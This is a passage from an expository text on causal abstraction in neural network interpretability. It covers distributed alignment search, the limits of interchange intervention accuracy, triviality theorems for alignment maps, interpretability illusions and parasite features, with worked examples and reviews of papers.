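4. In the base's rotated activation, it replaces the coordinates reserved for the variable with those of the source.
5. It rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers.
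6. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts R slightly to reduce the mismatch.

The computer repeats this for many pairs of inputs, changing only R and never the network's own weights. In symbols, steps 3 to 5 replace the base's activation with

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where P₁ keeps the coordinates reserved for the variable and P₀ keeps the rest. With several variables, each gets its own set of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind the method as a division of the activation into one subspace per variable and a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. Researchers originally had to find the right number of dimensions by trying several. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version called Boundless DAS that learns this number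 too.

DAS still needs someone to propose the algorithm. Saulus and colleagues point out that people can do this for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold. They try to learn the high-level model directly from measurements of the detailed system.

### What DAS found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a network trained on the equality task. The objects were random lists of numbers instead of 0s and 1s, and the network was right every time, even for objects it had not seen in training. DAS found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both relations. A search through groups of individual units reached only 0.60, and the closest match to the learned rotation that used individual units reached 0.73. So the network seems to compute the two relations, but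 along directions that don't line up with its individual units.

A rival algorithm stores only the identity of the first object and does everything else in the last step. It solves the task perfectly, so no behavioural test could rule it out. DAS searched for a rotation that fitted this algorithm, but its score never exceeded 0.55 in any layer. The high score for the two relations is therefore informative, because DAS does not give high scores to every algorithm that solves the task.

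For the algorithm with both relations, the best IIA also depended on the layer, falling to 0.67 in the second and 0.53 in the third. Perhaps the network has by then started to combine the relations into its answer, so there are no longer two separate values to swap. Someone who wanted to change what the network treats as "same" would have to do it in the first layer.

These scores are the best of three runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same data they used to train the rotation. The score of 1.00 comes from a network with 16 units in each layer. A rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, which limited how much it could memorise particular pairs. A rotation for a BERT layer, which has 768 dimensions, has nearly 295,000, so a test on new pairs is more important there.

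They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could in networks with vastly more hidden units than inputs, because it had so many random directions to choose from. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence for the high-level account in a wide layer than in a narrow one, unless the same search fails to find a high IIA in a random network of the same width.

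A second experiment used a version of BERT that decides whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in a single word. "They are in a taxi" implies "They are in a car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication, since people who are not in a taxi may still be in a car. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again found a perfect alignment, this time in layer 9.

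Geiger, Wu and colleagues then found that they could split the subspace for the word relation almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the fact that one implies the other. Copying both words from another input also copies the relation between them, so every swap had the predicted effect. In the equality network the same check failed, with scores around 0.50, which suggests that the network had replaced the objects with the relation between them.

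Both accounts of BERT support swapping the whole subspace. But if BERT stores the two words separately, an engineer could also change just one of them, and the algorithm has no variable for that change. A perfect IIA is evidence that the swap has the predicted effect, but it doesn't show that the variable's name is the best description of what the swap moved.

### What a high IIA leaves untested

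Perfect IIA for every variable does not guarantee that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) goes too far in taking it to indicate this. The hand-built equality network has perfect IIA, but it gives the wrong answer when two of its units are set to 5. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) argues that even perfect IIA does not certify a causal abstraction.

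One reason is that IIA measures only the output, whereas the equation for causal abstraction covers every variable in the account. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and a researcher has labelled one part "carry" and another "tens". Copying a carry of 0 into the run on 27 + 64 changes the answer to 81, as predicted. The part labelled "tens" should also change from 9 to 8, but the swap counts as a success under IIA even if that part stays at 9 and the carry affects the answer by another route. The researcher would notice the error by reading that part after the swap, or by swapping the part itself.

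Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark to test which errors various measures detect. It contains ten simulated systems, each with a known correct high-level account. For example, the ideal gas law describes a gas of colliding particles, and standard population equations describe the numbers of simulated predators and prey. Another system is an old computer chip simulated down to its transistors. The researchers also wrote false accounts of each system and scored the true and false accounts with more than thirty measures. Measures that compared only outputs, statistical information or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably separate the two. Measures based on interventions did much better, though not all of them worked.

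They then constructed six specific errors, and IIA detected only two. In one that it missed, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the false account has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 in normal runs, and they also agree on z after every interchange intervention. If we copy m from a run with x = 5 into any other run, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the account, but z is 13 in both. If an engineer instead sets m to 12, z becomes 15, while the account predicts 11.

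This account has the right structure but gets the scale of m wrong. Multiplying the system's m by 1.5 before comparing it with the account would make every prediction correct. Interchange interventions can't reveal such an error because they copy values between runs without specifying them. An account that has passed only this test therefore justifies copying m from another run, but not setting m to a chosen number.

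IIA also failed to detect an error about parts that the account leaves out. In this system, an output y is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is 1. In normal runs a and b are both 0, so "y copies m" is always right, however often someone swaps m. But if another edit sets a to 1, y will be 1 even when an engineer forces m to 0. Most accounts of neural networks cover a small fraction of the components, on the assumption that the others don't matter. Méloux and colleagues rightly call this a strong empirical claim that researchers have to test.

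Méloux and colleagues also describe a system in which x affects m and m affects y, paired with a false account in which x affects y directly. They report that IIA did not detect this error. That is puzzling, because copying m from another run would change y in the system but not in the account, and IIA as defined above should detect the difference. The failure may come from how they implemented the measure. Their version did detect an error that appears only in states no normal input produces, presumably because it tested some of those states, which ordinary interchange interventions never do.

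A test can also miss errors because it samples too few interventions. If an account fails on one intervention in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this kind of relationship on networks that rank the numbers in a list, where the false account was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. Longer lists made that rarer, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion. Random sampling can't reveal failures on interventions the researcher never includes, such as edits to several variables at once.

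They propose the *causal abstraction error* (CAE) as an alternative, the average mismatch between the account and the system over a broader set of interventions. These interventions set variables to chosen values instead of only copying them, change several variables at once, and add random disturbances to the parts the account leaves out. CAE detected all six errors, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. This is encouraging, but the same people designed the measure and the errors, and they knew the correct alignment map for every system, which nobody has for a large language model.

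CAE's broader test would reject the original account of the equality network if it included values like (5, 5), even though the account is correct for every value that an input can produce. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what someone wants to do with the network. Someone relying on the account can safely copy activations between inputs, but not turn a unit up to many times its normal activation. CAE also doesn't limit how complicated an alignment map can be, and Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived map could still make a false account pass.

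## Can every algorithm be mapped onto every network?

Philosophers worried about contrived maps long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor. Shagrir points out in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that such claims imply that a person and a rock have the same functional organisation. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that having a mind means carrying out the right computation.

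A small example shows how Putnam's argument works. A rock warming in the sun is 20.0°C at noon, then 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3°C over the next three minutes. A traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Let "red" stand for 20.0 or 20.3°C, "green" for 20.1°C and "amber" for 20.2°C. Under this map, the rock passes through the traffic light's states in the right order. The same method works for any other automaton and for any object that never returns to exactly the same state.

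Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation takes more than a matching sequence of states. The system must have separate parts for the separate components of the computation's state. The causal relations between those parts must also match the computation's rules, even for states the system never happens to enter. The rock fails this test because if it had started at 20.3°C, which also counts as red, the rules would have required green next, but it would have warmed to 20.4°C, which the map doesn't assign to any state.

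Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states in one particular run. This claim may matter for debates about minds, but a trace only lists what happened, so it can't help predict the result of an intervention.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction is vulnerable to arguments like Putnam's if the alignment map can be any reversible function. This is true even though causal abstraction seems to include Chalmers's requirement, since matching interventions must have matching results.

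### The theorem

According to the theorem, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation that would make the network give that answer.
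4. The network has enough layers and units to give every variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The interventions are interchange interventions, including ones that copy values from runs that already contain a swap.

A network that has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums and never computes a carry illustrates why the theorem holds. Under the second assumption, we can tell from the activation in a middle layer which sum the network is processing. A map can therefore convert that activation into two coordinates, the sum and the carry that the carry adder would compute for it. It converts the activation for 27 + 64 into (27 + 64, carry 1) and the activation for 18 + 11 into (18 + 11, carry 0).

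Copying the second carry into the first run gives (27 + 64, carry 0), a combination that no input produces. The map must convert this combination back into an activation, and we can choose any unused one that makes the network answer 81, perhaps one very close to the activation for 27 + 54. The answer then changes from 91 to 81, as the carry adder predicts. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to keep a record of earlier variables. Because the inputs can be numbered, there are always unused activations for the next combination.

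In this example, the map performs all the computation involving carries. Whoever builds it must already know what the carry adder would output after every swap, and which activations make the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for *transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models, when their weights are still random (ignoring rounding). But some networks violate it because they lose information, and they can't be mapped to an algorithm that uses that information later. In the hand-built equality network, for example, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same activations in the first hidden layer, so no map can recover from that layer whether the first object was 0 or 1.

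### Searching for the maps

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find such maps. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers, and measured IIA on inputs not used to train the map.

The first experiment used the equality task. With rotations, the algorithm that computes both relations again fitted the first layer well and the third badly. With a ten-layer reversible map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The conclusion that someone must edit the first layer to change what the network treats as "same" therefore depended on restricting the maps to rotations. Even in a network with random weights, which can't do the task, the most powerful maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

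The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters on completing sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models ever learned the task, but untrained models of every size had maps with an IIA of 100%. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to get the task right at around step 3,000. So the maps can exist even when the fifth assumption is false.

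The one exception was the rival algorithm that stores only the first object, whose IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network's activations did contain the first object, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to the limited capacity of their reversible network. This is plausible, but a low score is hard to interpret, because the network may work differently from the algorithm or the search may have been too weak to find a map that exists.

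A map can also exist without being learnable from examples. The proof assigns an activation to each combination separately, so knowing where to send (27 + 64, carry 0) doesn't help with (38 + 55, carry 0). In the carry adder, by contrast, holding one wire at 0 volts works for every sum. When Sutter and colleagues tested their language-model maps on names absent from training, IIA was low. The maps did work on new sentences with names from training, which the theorem doesn't explain. Presumably the maps had learned which activations make the model produce each of those names.

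### Levers for control

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but suggest it could be good news. The proof gives a method for making a network behave as if one variable of the algorithm had changed while the others stayed the same. On Woodward's view, good explanations provide this kind of control. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to imagine what more we could demand if we want to explain only a single, precisely defined behaviour.

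Their own example of a strange implementation, a circuit called M\*, is a good test of this reply. It solves the equality task for four binary inputs.

- D₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
- D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, otherwise 0
- answer: "yes" if D₂ = 1, otherwise "no"

D₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and nothing uses D₁, so D₁ is like the look-up adder's lamp. The usual algorithm has two variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second pair does. We can match B₁ with D₁. No node corresponds to B₂, but we can define it as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is right because the last two numbers differ. This change of coordinates loses no information, so the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of M\*.

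Suppose we want to set B₁ to 0 on this input. In the algorithm, both variables are then 0 and the answer becomes "yes". In the circuit, forcing D₁ to 0 leaves the answer at "no". It also changes B₂ to 1, because D₁ and D₂ are now equal. To get the predicted result for every input, we have to force D₁ to 0 and also replace the function that computes D₂ with one that ignores x₁ and x₂ and outputs 1 exactly when x₃ and x₄ differ. If we have already fixed B₂, D₂ needs a different function again.

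By this standard, even the look-up adder has a carry that can be controlled. "Forcing the carry to 0" would mean overwriting 3,645 entries in its table with numbers ten lower. The edit works, but only because the person making it has worked out each new answer with the carry adder's rules and written it into the table. So the account doesn't support the edit. Because the edit itself puts the predicted answers in the table, the prediction's success shows nothing about how the device worked beforehand.

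Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that M\* implements the algorithm. They don't think the ability to control the circuit can justify this denial, so they look for a justification in how a system handles new inputs. But a simple intervention distinguishes M\* from a circuit with real nodes for B₁ and B₂. Forcing B₁'s node to 0 in that circuit reverses the answer whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal, while forcing D₁ to 0 in M\* never changes the answer. Someone deciding which wire to cut needs to know this, and the algorithm gives the wrong prediction for M\* unless they also rewrite D₂.

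The example also suggests that the map is flawed because it does part of the algorithm's computation. The algorithm's last step compares B₁ with B₂, but the last step of M\* only copies D₂. The map makes the comparison when it converts B₁ and B₂ back into a value for D₂. In the rotated network of the previous section, by contrast, the map only changes the axes, and the network itself still computes whether both inputs are 1.

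### Many accounts without contrived maps

Even if complicated maps were banned, a network could still have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search through every possible explanation of a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The maps assigned ranges of activation in individual units or groups of units to 0 or 1, without rotating the activations.

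Starting from circuits, the researchers found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each as sets of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tested two and found that both could be mapped onto the network, in a total of 159 ways. These mappings are more troubling than the circuit interpretations because each had an IIA of 100%.

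Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR has only four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so perhaps unsurprisingly, many explanations fit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. But a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had many, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

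Some of these accounts are compatible for practical purposes. Two mappings that place the same variable in different layers may both be right, just as an engineer can replace a signal at either end of a wire. The paper counts them as incompatible because they describe different causal pathways, but it also discusses the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to support prediction and control. On that view, rival accounts are a problem when they predict different results for the same intervention. Preferring the simplest account never narrowed the options to one explanation in these experiments, and the paper questions why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different account.

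### Two accounts of the same networks

A similar disagreement arose over networks that people had interpreted by hand. The networks' task was to combine two elements of a mathematical *group*. The group S₅, for instance, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and convert the product back into a rearrangement. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for S₅ and S₆ but concluded that each unit checks whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a set called a *coset*, such as all the rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place. On their account, if the combined rearrangement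 is outside the set, the unit makes the network more confident in the answers outside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute to motivate their list of explanatory virtues.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared the accounts by trying to turn them into compact proofs of a network's accuracy. A program uses an account to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, then calculates the margin by which this network scores the right answer above the others and how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds the largest possible difference, the real network must also be right. A good account should let the program guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

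Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset account gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all of them. The matrix account left part of the computation unexplained, and they could not get a useful guarantee from it either. They then proposed that the networks use a small set of vectors that the group's matrices permute. In the main case, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This third account gave an average accuracy guarantee of 50.4%, rising to 91.7% for the 55 networks that showed no visible departure from it. Computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

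The new account explains why both earlier teams were partly right. The vectors move according to matrices, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had noticed. A unit that depends on where one vector ends up responds the same way to all rearrangements that send that vector to the same place, and those rearrangements form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's input weights have the new structure exactly when they have both of the older properties. Each team had therefore described part of the same weights, but neither had fully worked out how the units combine to produce an answer.

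Interventions had not exposed the gap. Stander and colleagues had run several to check the coset account, and when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that the account can't fit, the results were qualitatively similar. Proofs have limits too, since a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the account was poorly translated into a proof, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Even a guarantee of 100% covers normal runs, so it doesn't directly support predictions about what happens when the network is edited.

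### Which maps to allow

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. One reason, independent of how well linear methods have worked, is that a standard layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. It can therefore read a direction in a single step, but would need more computation to undo a curved encoding. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they treat information that can be decoded linearly as easy for the rest of the brain to read. Allowing only linear maps would also exclude the map for M\*, because a linear map can't check whether D₁ and D₂ are equal.

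But networks don't have to store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The same symbol at two positions then lies along a single line, and no rotation can separate the two. In 2025, they knew of no comparable case in a large pretrained language model. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, since most researchers had been searching with linear methods.

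Sutter and colleagues face the same circularity. In their largest language model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability. This inclines them towards the linear view, though they say they can't justify that formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task by itself. They recommend deciding case by case, and compare the problem to an older, unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be.

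Researchers can compare a map's score with its score on an untrained network without assuming anything about how networks store information. The eight-layer map fails this check, so its score is not evidence of what the trained model had learned. The linear maps pass because they came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

Researchers can also fix the map before they test it. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if every physical system implements every computation, it is far from trivial to say that a system implements a computation under one particular way of regarding it. For example, once an engineer has decided that 5 volts means a carry of 1, whether holding the wire at 0 volts changes 91 to 81 is a matter of fact. Fixing the map in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it after each surprising result, though it doesn't settle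 which map to use.

None of these restrictions guarantees a unique account, since the 159 mappings for XOR didn't need rotations. It may be more useful to ask whether the remaining accounts predict the same results for the interventions someone plans to make. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick et al., 2026) presents a method that repeatedly runs an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted intervention, up to a chosen cost, would separate the remaining candidates. If the true account was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate then correctly predicts the results of all those interventions, including the ones nobody ran.

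The method was tested on networks that read images of three coloured digits. The ink colour always matched the size of the digit, so ordinary images could not show whether a network was using shape or colour. The method determined what each network was responding to with an average of 13.6 edits per image. But its guarantee fails if the true account is not among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the remaining candidates could agree with one another and still be wrong about interventions on that unit. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

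## When an intervention produces the effect it is meant to detect

Allowing only rotations and other linear maps excludes the contrived maps that can fit any algorithm to any network. But a linear map can still pass a test for the wrong reason. An interchange intervention may put the network in a state that leads to the predicted answer by a route the network never uses in normal runs, in which case the intervention has created the effect it was meant to detect.

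### An unread unit and an idle one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with one input x and three hidden units to show that an intervention can produce the effect it is meant to detect.

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output: 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and copy parts of its state from a run on 5.

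| Copied from the run on 5 | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the result of copying the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the run on 5 into the run on 1. This coordinate is 1/√2 in the run on 1 and 5/√2 in the run on 5. Raising it to 5/√2 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ gives the same output, and the two interventions agree for every pair of inputs. The coordinate affects the output only through the idle unit, even though it differs between the runs only because of the unread unit.

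The claim that the mixed direction stores the input would therefore have an IIA of 100%. Researchers copy values between runs partly so that the edited values are ones the network really produces, but this copy sets h₂ to 2, which no input does. If the claim were true, copying both h₁ and h₂ would also change the output to 5, but the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues then found something similar in GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. To answer correctly, the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to search a block of 3,072 units in layer 8 for one direction that carries this information. An earlier study of the circuit had found that this block contributes little to the task. The block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect later layers.

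They measured how far each copy lowered the log odds of "Mary" over "John". A drop of 100% would make the two names equally likely. Copying along the direction that DAS found lowered the log odds by 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect later layers shrank the drop to 13.5%. Copying the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They even found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

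For comparison, they ran DAS on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. There the copy lowered the log odds by 140.7%, and removing the part that the relevant later attention heads can't read only reduced this to 127.5%. They recommend searching in the residual stream because all earlier information at that position has to pass through it.

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts. Makelov and colleagues showed that a well-known method of rewriting a fact in a model's weights, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is roughly equivalent to an edit along one direction of a block's activations. The method can therefore succeed in a block that played no part in recalling the fact. That may not matter to someone who only wants the model to say the tower is in Rome, but a successful edit isn't evidence that the block stored the original location.

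### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept the calculations but reject the word "illusion". They regard the results as facts about how networks spread information over many units.

Their first argument is that the test for illusions also rejects h₃. The test keeps only the part of a direction that later weights read and checks whether copying along it still works. In the small network, the output reads the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃'s direction along this is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change. The mixed direction keeps two fifths of its effect by the same calculation, so h₃, the working unit, does worse on the test than the supposed illusion.

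These figures depend on not rescaling the shortened vectors. If we rescale them to length 1, both become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and copying along that direction has the full effect. The test doesn't identify h₃ as the working part in either version. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers read 768 dimensions of the block instead of one.

The second argument rewrites the network in different coordinates. If p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2, the output is √2p + √2q + h₃, and for the input x the three terms are x, −x and x. We can therefore describe the network as copying the input by two routes and cancelling one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between working and illusory directions is artificial in their small example. They think it is better founded in language models, where removing it by a change of coordinates would mean mixing the activations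 of components that seem to do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Copying along the direction in the layer-8 block changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own tests, the best direction in the residual stream reached 70%. They add that a 50% drop in log odds can be trivial, such as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 usually prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in log odds reduces that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. The objection to the experiments on facts seems stronger, because those searches trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only have learned to produce the other fact's answer.

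The remaining dispute is how to describe a block that has no overall effect but contains a direction that does. Makelov and colleagues find it unlikely that strong features would often cancel almost exactly. They argue that such directions should exist in nearly every block between two communicating components, and that it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. In the small network, "x" and "x − x + x" are equally good for predicting interventions, as long as the second description includes the −x. A description that mentions the mixed direction should also include what cancels it.

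### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that an intervention can produce the effect it is meant to detect under more ordinary conditions than the presence of an unread unit and an idle one. One direction has to separate the inputs into two groups, and another has to steer the output. A search for an alignment map can then combine the two directions even if the network never uses the first to set the second. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

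Suppose a model conjugates verbs correctly, and we add a unit that is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this unit, so its behaviour doesn't change. But a map can pick out a direction halfway between the new unit and the model's own direction for verb number. Copying the activation's component along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also moves the activation along the number direction, which can change "is" to "are".

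They prove that a reversible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions.

1. There is a steering direction with a threshold s. The output shows one behaviour whenever the activation's coordinate along this direction is above s, and the other whenever it is below −s.
2. There is a separating direction with a threshold t. Every input in one group has a coordinate above t along it, and every input in the other group has one below −t.
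3. The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + s)/2t. Here max is the size of the largest steering coordinate among the inputs, gap is the smallest distance between the size of a steering coordinate and s, and spread is the widest range within one group along the separating direction.

The third condition ensures that the map can amplify differences by a suitable factor k. Copying between groups must push even the most distant activation past the threshold, so k × 2t must exceed max + s. Copying within a group must not push any activation across it, so k × spread must stay below gap. For example, if s is 1, t is 5 and the steering coordinates are between 2 and 3 in size, k must be above 0.4, and each group must span less than 2.5 along the separating direction. The conditions don't require the two directions to be related. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers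 rotations.

The first experiment used an algorithm that gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, which no competent model of English should follow. Sutter and colleagues searched for it in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using maps that rotate the activation and then apply a linear map to only two of the new coordinates. Copying one of these coordinates gave them strong control over whether the verb was singular or plural, more than a rotation alone did. A researcher would immediately see that the unedited model does not follow this algorithm, because it also prefers a singular verb after "the woman".

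The second experiment looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. The carry is a more plausible target, and a public benchmark for interpretability methods had included it. Rotations had failed to find it, but with the slightly more flexible maps, copying the carry had the predicted effect on most test pairs at the best layer.

To find out what the map had detected, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane it had selected and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but they all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by ten only along the other diagonal. When the researchers mapped a feature that the model does use, the grammatical number of a subject and its verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that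 produce singular and plural verbs.

They then removed the plane from the activation. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes gave 99.12% ± 0.13. If the plane held the model's only record of the carry, removing it should have caused far more errors, because 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so Sutter and colleagues treat this result as strong evidence rather than proof. They could also link the direction that separates sums by their carry to changes in the answer of amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not produce.

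The term "parasite feature" is still somewhat vague, because such a feature joins two "causally independent" directions, and Sutter and colleagues don't give a general definition of that phrase. They say it is enough that the concepts are unrelated, like gender and verb number, or that moving along one direction doesn't shift the threshold on the other. A carry and a change of ten are related concepts, so the first condition doesn't apply, and the case against the carry depends on the map of the plane and the removal test.

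An edit that uses a parasite feature can still work reliably on similar sums. But an engineer can't conclude from this that Llama uses this variable to compute the sums, or that repairing the variable would correct a mistake.

### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, copying one direction lowered the log odds by 140.7%, while copying the entire activation lowered them by 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how copying one direction can have a larger effect than copying the entire activation.

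Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w list how fast the output changes as each unit changes. To first order, which means treating these rates as constant, copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. Copying along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so it changes the output by (w·d)(d·Δ). If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are perpendicular directions that span the whole space, the movements along them add up to Δ, and therefore

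(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ) = w·Δ.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

This is exact in the three-unit network because the network is linear. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), copying everything raises the output by 4. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and h₃ contributes 4.

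The most any direction can contribute is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|), about 8.3 here, and the direction halfway between w and Δ reaches it. Copying along that direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the run being copied from had an output of only 5. A search that rewards larger effects would therefore choose this direction over h₃.

DAS usually trains its map with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the consequences at the last state before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the input. DAS produced a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each of the fourteen models was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of copying the whole activation. When they started from the same directions but penalised any deviation from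 the effect of replacing the input, DAS typically ended within about 3% of that effect. Only the objective had changed, so it was responsible for most of the excess.

In earlier layers, they compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when combined with copying at one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

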